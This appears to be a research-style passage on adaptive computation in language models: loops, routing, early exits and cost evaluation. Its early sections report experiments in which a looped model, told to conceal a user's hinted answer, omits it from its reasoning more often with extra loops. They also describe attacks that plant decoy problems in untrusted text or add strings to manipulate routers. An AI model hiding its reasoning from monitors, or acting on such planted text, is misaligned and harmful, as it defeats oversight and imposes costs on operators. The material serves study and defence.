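Training that penalizes a model for every token may therefore make its chain of thought harder to monitor, which accuracy tests don't measure. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) cites a paper by Bryce Little whose title states this result, *Length penalties make chain-of-thought less monitorable*.

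### Extra loops leave no text

Looped models also raise this concern, because a monitor can't read the computation in their extra loops. Wang and colleagues tested whether more loops make the written reasoning less informative. They ran two reasoning versions of Ouro on eight tasks, with four, six and eight loops. In five of the tasks, the prompt included the right answer as the user's guess, and the monitor checked whether the reasoning mentioned relying on it.

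The score accounts for questions the model could have solved without the guess. Suppose the model gets 40% right without the guess and 80% with it. At least half of the correct answers then depend on the guess, so the monitor should flag at least half of them. If it flags 30% of the correct answers, the score is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%.

When the prompt told the model to conceal the guess, more loops lowered the score on three tasks. The results for Ouro 1.4B were:

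| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The other five tasks showed no consistent decline. Responses were generally about as long with eight loops as with four, so shorter text doesn't explain the drop. In some examples, the model openly worked towards the user's guess with four loops, while with eight it gave the same answer without mentioning the guess.

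The experiment doesn't show that halting early makes a model easier to monitor. Ouro was trained with four loops, so six and eight are outside its normal range, and it ran all the loops for every token. With only two loops, the model repeated itself too often to test. Looping itself may also matter little. Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its layers twice, averaged 78.8% when told to conceal the guess, while six ordinary models of similar size or depth averaged 66% to 79%. These models differ in much besides looping, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one within Ouro.

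Fewer loops could also make a model less safe. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Ouro's developers that Ouro became safer with more loops, even beyond the four used in training. A developer may therefore have to choose between safer answers and more informative reasoning.

One possible remedy is to monitor the loops directly. Olszowiec and colleagues passed the state after each loop through the model's own output layer to see which token it would have chosen. In six of eight models, 76% to 89% of answer tokens had settled after the first loop. In Huginn, only 33% had, and it took 8 to 11 of 16 loops to reach 90%. This method shows when the model chooses a token but not why, so it can't yet replace written reasoning.

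Concern about looped models grew in September 2026 after reports that GPT-6 Astra uses this design. According to Fortune (2026), several safety researchers worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until a model's reasoning became completely opaque. OpenAI says in Astra's system card that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain the model's greater control over its written reasoning.

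### More computation for sensitive conversations

Since developers can change the amount of reasoning for each request, Zaremba and colleagues suggested using more reasoning when the stakes are high. In September 2025, OpenAI announced such a policy in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected. OpenAI's tests had shown that reasoning models apply safety guidelines more consistently and resist adversarial prompts better.

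A system can allocate computation by risk instead of difficulty. Suppose that reasoning cuts the chance of a wrong answer to a mathematics question from 40% to 10%, and the chance of a bad reply to someone in distress from 2% to 1%. If all errors mattered equally, reasoning would help 30 times as much on the mathematics question. But if a bad reply to the person in distress is 100 times as harmful, reasoning helps more than three times as much on that message, even though the model usually replies well without it.

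When a system sends sensitive messages to a reasoning model, most of the messages it flags may be harmless. If one message in 1,000 is sensitive, and a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about 92% of the flagged messages are harmless. If a reasoning answer takes ten times as much computation as a fast one, sending all flagged messages to the reasoning model raises the average computation per message by only about 10%. Some users also get a slower answer, or a different model from the one they chose.

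A fast model is sometimes suitable for risky inputs. In October 2025, OpenAI updated the fast GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress and began routing sensitive parts of conversations to it, so that those people would get help quickly.

### Inputs designed to waste computation

An attacker can try to make an adaptive system use more computation without changing its answers. Against image classifiers with early exits, this means altering an image so that no early exit is confident enough to return an answer. *A Panda?* (2020) introduced such an attack, DeepSloth, and tested it on Shallow-Deep Networks and Multi-Scale Dense Networks. Images altered by earlier methods to cause wrong answers still exited early, so DeepSloth had to target the exits.

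The DeepSloth attack eliminated 90% to 100% of the benefit of early exits. It made responses 1.5 to 5 times slower in a typical arrangement where a small device runs the first layers and a server runs the rest. A more constrained version removed 5% to 45% of the benefit. The attack also worked in some cases where the attacker knew little about the network. Adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data, is a standard defence against wrong answers, but it didn't protect the exits adequately.

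The damage has a limit, because an image can't pass through more layers than the network has. In the twelve-layer example, an attack that blocks every early exit raises the mean depth by two-thirds, from 7.2 to 12. That can still overload a service whose operator bought only enough hardware for the average.

Reasoning models have no such limit unless the developer sets one. *OverThink* (2025) describes an attack on applications in which a reasoning model reads material from untrusted sources, such as web pages. The attacker adds a decoy problem that triggers long reasoning but leaves the expected answer unchanged, so the user has little reason to suspect anything. The attacker needs only to get text in front of the model, and someone else pays for the tokens. The largest increases in reasoning tokens were:

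| Test | Largest increase |
|---|---|
| SQuAD, questions about a passage | 46-fold |
| FreshQA, questions about current facts | 27-fold |
| Coding agents | 12.7-fold |
| MuSR, multistep reasoning | 12-fold |
| Inputs that include images | 2.7-fold |

These figures are maximums, so a typical attack may have a smaller effect. At $10 per million tokens, a 46-fold increase in reasoning tokens from a baseline of 1,000 would raise their total cost from one cent to 46 cents. Common defences, including filters for planted instructions and paraphrasing of the untrusted text, were largely ineffective.

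A hard cap on tokens limits the damage even if an attack goes undetected. If an ordinary request uses 1,000 tokens and the cap is 8,000, an attack can raise its use at most eightfold. A cap of 4,000 halves the worst case but cuts off more of the legitimate requests that need long reasoning. In agents, the cap has to cover the whole task, because an attack can also increase the number of model calls.

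A cap can also let an attacker use up the budget with a decoy, which may leave the model too little computation to answer the user's question or check whether a request is safe. Zaremba and colleagues' automated attacker sometimes found such decoys on its own.

They also tested the reverse, a prompt that makes the model reason less and so leaves it more open to other attacks. This attack worked well on o1-mini but much less well on o1-preview. An operator can look for unusually short reasoning as well as unusually long reasoning, though some of the requests that produce it are legitimate. Requiring a minimum amount of reasoning would prevent the attack more directly, but it would save less computation on every easy request.

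### Manipulating a router

An attacker who targets a router usually wants it to choose the stronger, more expensive model. ChatGPT's router openly allowed this by responding to "think hard about this", but an operator with a fixed budget may not want every user to have that choice. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) found short sequences of text that made routers choose the stronger model when added to any question. The sequences worked on open-source and commercial routers, with or without access to the router's internals, and didn't make the answers worse.

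The extra computation grows with the share of manipulated requests. In the earlier example, the router sent 20% of requests to the strong model, which used 10 units per request, and the average across all requests was 2.8 units. If a tenth of all requests are manipulated and always reach the strong model, the average rises by about a quarter, to 3.5 units.

A simple defence is to reject text that a language model rates as unnatural. Shafran and colleagues got around this by finding sequences that were natural enough to pass. *RerouteGuard* (2026) tested three kinds of attack on four routers. The attacks had an average success rate above 80%, and the added text often worked by making a question look more complex. The paper proposes a filter trained to tell such text from real complexity. In its tests, the filter detected all the attacks and wrongly flagged just under 4% of normal requests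 on average.

If only ten of 10,000 requests were attacks, even that 4% error rate would produce about 400 false alarms, or 40 for each attack. Blocking flagged requests would turn away all the users behind those false alarms. Sending the requests to a weaker model would be milder, but could deny the strong model to people with hard questions. An operator can avoid judging individual requests by limiting how often each user gets the strong model, but this also restricts honest users with many hard questions.

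### What response time can reveal

When computation depends on the input, a system's response time reveals something about the input. Suppose a classifier checks skin photographs, 10% of which show a disease. If 90% of the healthy photographs exit early but only 30% of the diseased ones do, an observer who sees a slow response can raise the estimated chance of disease from 10% to 44% without seeing the photograph or the answer.

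*The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference* (2023) describes itself as the first work to use timing against the privacy and integrity of machine learning. According to *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026), Kannan and colleagues later inferred the predicted class from the response time and the exit an input took. *Weaponizing the Exit* itself considers an attacker who tampers with the model before someone else deploys it, so that the exits can reveal a property unrelated to the model's task, such as a person's race in a system that estimates age. Developers who use exit networks from outside sources therefore need to check more than the networks' accuracy.

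Language models can leak information in a similar way when they draft several tokens and then check them, as LayerSkip does. How many drafted tokens are accepted depends on the text and affects the size of the data packets sent to the user. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, cites work that used these patterns to identify queries with over 90% accuracy. Routing by risk could leak more sensitive information. If only flagged conversations go to a slower model, someone watching the network could take a delay as a sign that the user is in distress.

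The obvious defence is to hold back every answer until the slowest path would have finished. This gives up the faster responses but still saves computation, because the hardware can process other inputs in the meantime. Rounding response times up to a few fixed values would keep some of the speed and leak less information than exact times do.

Equal response times may not prevent leaks if the attacker can take measurements on the same processor. *GATEBLEED* (2025) exploits the way a processor cuts power to its matrix unit to save energy, which changes how long later matrix instructions take. On an early-exit network modelled on BranchyNet, these timings revealed an input's path with 99.7% accuracy, although both paths took essentially the same total time. With an early-exit transformer, similar timings also helped reveal whether an example had been in the training data.

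## How to test an adaptive system

Suppose an adaptive system is said to cut computing costs by 40% without losing accuracy. A good test checks whether a smaller fixed system would do as well for the same money, whether the saving lasts when the service is busy, and whether accuracy holds on different kinds of input as well as on average. The first step is to choose the tasks.

### Choose tasks with room to improve

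If a model already solves a task at its lowest effort setting, running it at a higher one shows how much more computation it uses but can't show a benefit. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* gives two examples. Eight models had to rebuild the core of 13 kinds of industrial software from written specifications. All eight got full marks on two of them, a system for running factory production and one for managing product designs and parts lists. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed those two and failed the other 11. A task on which every system gets full marks is called saturated, and it can't be used to compare effort levels or models.

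Saturated tasks also shrink the average gain. Suppose 80 of 100 tasks are saturated and higher effort raises success on the other 20 from 40% to 60%. Overall success rises only from 88% to 92%. Tasks that no setting can solve have the same effect. Easy tasks still belong in the test if real users send them, because most of the savings come from them. But the tester should report the harder tasks separately. It is best to pick the harder tasks from trial runs and measure them with new runs, since some tasks will look improvable only by luck.

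Graders also need testing. The same study found 28 faults in its grading programs and other test materials, 24 of which caused correct work to fail. In all but one case, the researchers had first attributed the failure to the model. In a cascade, rejecting correct work makes an easy task look hard and triggers an unnecessary retry.

### Compare systems at the same cost

The tester should choose thresholds on development data, by risk control or a simpler rule, and keep them fixed for the final test. Otherwise the system may score well only because its settings happen to suit the test questions. The tester should also check that the provider applies the settings. In the software study, one provider accepted a limit on output length but silently ignored it. Kapoor and colleagues found while building their leaderboard that some providers change a model without changing its name.

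The next step is to compare the adaptive system with simpler ways of using the same budget. Here is an invented example:

| System | Mean cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small setting for every input | 1 | 70% |
| Large setting for every input | 5 | 82% |
| Small or large, chosen by coin flip | 3 | 76% |
| Medium setting for every input | 3 | 78% |
| Adaptive system | 3 | 77% |
| Oracle | 3 | 84% |

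The adaptive system uses 40% less computation than the large setting and scores five points lower. The medium setting, which is the matched-compute baseline, is simpler and scores higher than the adaptive system. The oracle beats the coin flip by eight points, so the inputs differ enough for good choices to help, but the adaptive system beats the coin flip by only one point.

The tester should plot accuracy against computation over the whole useful range, because the best method can change with the budget. Nguyen's two-sample probe, for example, clearly beat an equal split at four samples per question but not at 16. Choosing at random between two systems can reach any point on the straight line between them on this plot, so an adaptive system has to be above that line to be useful. A stricter random baseline keeps the adaptive system's amounts of computation but shuffles them among the inputs,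 as Wu and colleagues did with loop counts.

If the tester runs each setting several times, they can choose the oracle's settings using half of the runs and score those choices on the other half, which removes much of the oracle's advantage from lucky runs.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, showed how much controlling for cost can change a comparison's conclusions. They reran three elaborate programming agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, alongside some very simple methods. One of these, called warming, retries up to five times if the program fails the example tests, making the model's choices a little more random each time. It was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. Two of those agents cost over 50% more than warming, and the third cost over 50 times more. Papers on the elaborate agents had credited planning and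 reflection for their accuracy, without checking whether plain retries would do as well. HumanEval is an easy test, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that planning and reflection may help on harder programming tasks.

### Count what the decision costs

The total should include every router call, confidence check and abandoned first attempt. It should also include calls that return a wrong answer or none, since the customer pays for them. When Sun and colleagues tested effort levels, they counted each policy's selection calls and both attempts after a retry.

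Some decisions appear to take no computation because the experiment makes them with information that a real system wouldn't have. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends the label "oracle-assisted" for any retry that happens only because the evaluator knows the first answer is wrong. The example tests in HumanEval come with the problem, so a retry based on them doesn't need this label.

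Adaptive systems also have one-off costs, such as training a router or searching for good settings. In another experiment in *AI Agents That Matter*, searching for shorter prompts cut the running cost of a question-answering system by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama-3-70B, at similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of the search after about 1,350 tasks. Someone with only 500 questions would therefore lose money, while a busy service could recover the cost within minutes.

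### Time the system under a realistic load

Operation counts can't show how much time a batch wastes on waiting for its slowest member, so the tester has to run the system on real hardware with the expected traffic. Measured speed also gives a cost in money for a model that runs on rented hardware. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for Qwen3 models on an Nvidia H200, a processor that rented for $3.49 an hour, with separate speeds for reading the prompt and writing the answer. The calculation amounts to

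cost = (hourly price ÷ 3,600) × (input tokens ÷ reading speed + output tokens ÷ writing speed)

with speeds in tokens per second. Suppose that the processor writes 100 tokens per second for a single request and 2,000 per second in total for a full batch. Writing 10,000 tokens then costs 9.7 cents alone and about half a cent in the batch. A saving measured on single requests may therefore say little about the cost of a busy service.

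Averages also hide the slow and expensive cases. Moon reports the spread of costs for the two series of 150 calls to Claude Sonnet 5:

| Cost per call, in cents | Mean | Median | 95th percentile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort unset | 7.0 | 4.1 | 24.4 | 53.3 |
| Effort set to high | 8.0 | 4.2 | 31.7 | 58.7 |

The medians are almost equal, so most of the difference between the means probably comes from a few calls that used a lot of computation. Estimates of rare cases need a lot of data. Moon decided in advance to report a 95th percentile only with at least 20 different problems and a 99th percentile only with at least 100.

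The user's waiting time can cost more than running the model. For SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, Sun and colleagues estimate a cost of $1.24 per task at extra high effort, or $4.62 if the user waits for the agent and their time is valued at the average US wage.

### Count losses and gains separately

Two systems with the same accuracy can fail on different inputs, so the tester should count the inputs that only the adaptive system gets wrong and those that only it gets right. Comparing results input by input also reveals smaller differences than comparing averages. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol at extra high effort solved 34 of 44 tasks in the original SWE-Bench Pro and 26 in the corrected version. The margins of error overlap, but eight tasks changed from solved to unsolved and none changed the other way, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

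The simplest way to measure how many losses and gains are due to chance is to run the same setting twice and count the tasks whose results change. If ten tasks change between two identical runs, ten changes between low and high effort are weak evidence that effort made a difference. The amount of thinking also varies between runs. When Chen and colleagues asked three models the same contest problems six times, the longest thinking was on average 2.6 times as long as the shortest, and in one case 9.7 times.

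Repeated runs don't replace a varied set of questions, however. Moon's 150 calls with effort unset covered only 30 problems, and 91.3% of the answers were right. If the 150 answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 87% to 96%. Moon instead resampled whole problems, keeping the five answers to each together, and got a wider interval of 81% to 99%.

### Check separate groups and change the mix

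Suppose that an adaptive system handles 1,000 inputs, 50 of which belong to a rare group, such as requests in a less common language:

| Group | Inputs | Right with full computation | Lost | Gained | Right with the adaptive system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 950 | 855 (90%) | 10 | 20 | 865 (91%) |
| Rare | 50 | 40 (80%) | 11 | 1 | 30 (60%) |
| All | 1,000 | 895 (89.5%) | 21 | 21 | 895 (89.5%) |

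Total losses and gains balance, so overall accuracy is unchanged, but accuracy in the rare group has fallen by 20 points. Chance would rarely produce a split as uneven as 11 to 1, so the damage is probably real. If the tester checks many groups, though, a few will look worse by chance, so they need new data to confirm that a drop is real.

Accuracy on the inputs that got the least computation helps to locate the problem, but it should be compared with the accuracy of full computation on the same inputs. These inputs are usually easy, so their accuracy can be high even if the exit rule is bad. Suppose that 30 of the 50 rare inputs stop early, and that the adaptive system gets 14 of those 30 right while full computation gets 24 right. All of the rare group's losses then come from stopping too soon, and a stricter threshold for that group might fix them.

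The average is also reliable only while the rare group stays rare. If its share grows from 5% to 20%, the adaptive system's accuracy falls to 84.8%, compared with 88.0% for full computation. A tester can calculate this drop before launch by reweighting the groups, but should repeat the whole test when new kinds of input arrive. Safety tests also need separate results for each effort level, because good behaviour at one level may not carry over to another.

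### Cost of pass

Accuracy and cost often have to go into one number, for example when a buyer compares many models. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, use the expected spending needed to get one correct answer:

cost of pass = cost per attempt ÷ probability that an attempt succeeds

Cost of pass is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. A model that costs 3 cents per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time has a cost of pass of 5 cents, while one that costs 8 cents and succeeds 80% of the time has a cost of pass of 10 cents. If a model never succeeds, its cost of pass is infinite. Erol and colleagues therefore include a human expert as a fallback and use whichever is cheaper for each problem. On AIME 2024, this gave an average of $15.33 per problem with the small model Llama-3.1-8B and $2.03 with the reasoning model o3-mini, because the expert had to do most of the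 work when paired with the small model. They also found that majority voting rarely improved accuracy enough to justify its cost.

The average cost of a correct answer depends heavily on how it is calculated. Suppose two problems cost 10 cents per attempt and have success rates of 90% and 10%. One attempt at each costs 20 cents in total and gives one correct answer on average, so by Moon's method a correct answer costs 20 cents. But the cost of pass is 11 cents for the first problem and $1.00 for the second, which averages 56 cents. The higher figure is more useful to someone who needs every problem solved, while the lower one suits someone who will try each problem once and accept some failures.

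Cost of pass assumes that the user can recognise a correct answer and that a wrong one does no harm beyond the money spent generating it. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) relaxes the second assumption by putting a price on each error. For example, if reasoning costs 5 cents more per question and prevents an error on a quarter of the questions, it is worth using when an error costs more than 20 cents. On difficult MATH problems, reasoning models became the better choice, on average, at an error price of about 20 cents. When waiting was also priced, at up to $5 a minute, they were the better choice only if an error cost more than about $10.

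### When a lower price leads to a higher bill

The cost per attempt has to come from measured use. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen and colleagues ran eight models on nine benchmarks and compared the bills with the listed prices. The results for three of the models were:

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed price, input plus output, per million tokens of each | $15.75 | $30.00 | $3.50 |
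| Bill for AIME | $6.19 | $9.45 | $3.13 |
| Bill for SimpleQA, short factual questions | $68.67 | $41.23 | $16.49 |
| Bill for MMLU-Pro, questions on many subjects | $35.15 | $74.01 | $219.47 |
| Bill for all nine benchmarks | $527 | $768 | $643 |

Gemini 3 Flash's listed price was 78% lower than GPT-5.2's, but its total bill was 22% higher. Thinking tokens caused most such reversals. When Chen and colleagues left these tokens out of the bills, the number of reversals fell by 70%. The May 2026 revision of their paper covers 12 benchmarks, including some for agents, and adds a second cause, the number of turns an agent takes.

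The study measured cost separately from accuracy, so the models that cost more to run might also have given better answers. The models also ran with different reasoning settings. The largest reversal, 28-fold, was between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and Haiku ran without extended thinking.

Which model is cheaper also depends on the mix of questions. Per question, GPT-5.2 was about 5.4 cents cheaper than Claude Opus 4.6 on AIME and about 0.6 cents more expensive on SimpleQA. In a mixture of the two, GPT-5.2 would be cheaper overall if more than about one question in ten came from AIME. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* also reports differences by question type. Open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones in general, and up to 10 times as many on simple factual questions. The extra tokens sometimes cancelled out the open-weight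 models' lower prices.

### Which tokens were unnecessary?

A bill shows how many tokens a system used but not how many it needed. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng and colleagues define waste as text that can be removed from an agent's record without losing useful work. They distinguish four kinds: restating what is already in the context, fetching the same information twice, padding text with phrases that don't advance the task, and taking detours that turn out to be unnecessary. The first three count as strict waste, but detours are a separate category because exploring may have been sensible at the time.

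A language model marked the waste in each record, and across all records it marked about 18% of the output tokens. Such a judge can be wrong, so Zeng and colleagues checked it by deleting the marked text and letting the agent continue. They did this with Kimi K3, whose full reasoning is visible. In the most demanding test, they removed restatements and padding from the reasoning at every turn, and the model then chose its next action from what was left. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, and MCP-Atlas, in which agents must find their way among many unfamiliar tools:

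| Reasoning deleted | Solved, SWE-bench Verified | Solved, MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| Restatements and padding (41% and 46% of the reasoning) | 89.5% | 62.3% |
| All | 73.0% | 56.0% |

Deleting everything did much more damage, so the judge was mostly right about which text mattered. The judge was less reliable early in a task. When Zeng and colleagues deleted the strict waste from only the first turn on MCP-Atlas, the success rate fell from 75.3% to 65.6%. Nine tasks that had succeeded now failed, and none that had failed now succeeded.

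The experiment doesn't show that an agent could save 41% to 46% of its reasoning tokens. Kimi K3 had written the text before the judge removed it, and the judge and the rewritten actions used additional tokens. Restating a fact may also have helped the model write the useful sentences that followed, which stayed in. To save these tokens, a developer would have to train a model not to write the kind of text the judge removed, then test its accuracy again.

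A low share of waste doesn't mean that the computation was necessary. When Zeng and colleagues cut off internet access, agents wrote much more as they kept retrying downloads that couldn't work, yet the measured share of waste fell because each retry looked reasonable by itself. Similarly, on tasks that Kimi K3 solved at both high and max effort, max cost 1.62 times as much, but the share of waste rose only from 23.7% to 24.9%. The judge rated most of the additional work at max as useful, and only a comparison with the results at high effort shows that these tasks didn't need it.
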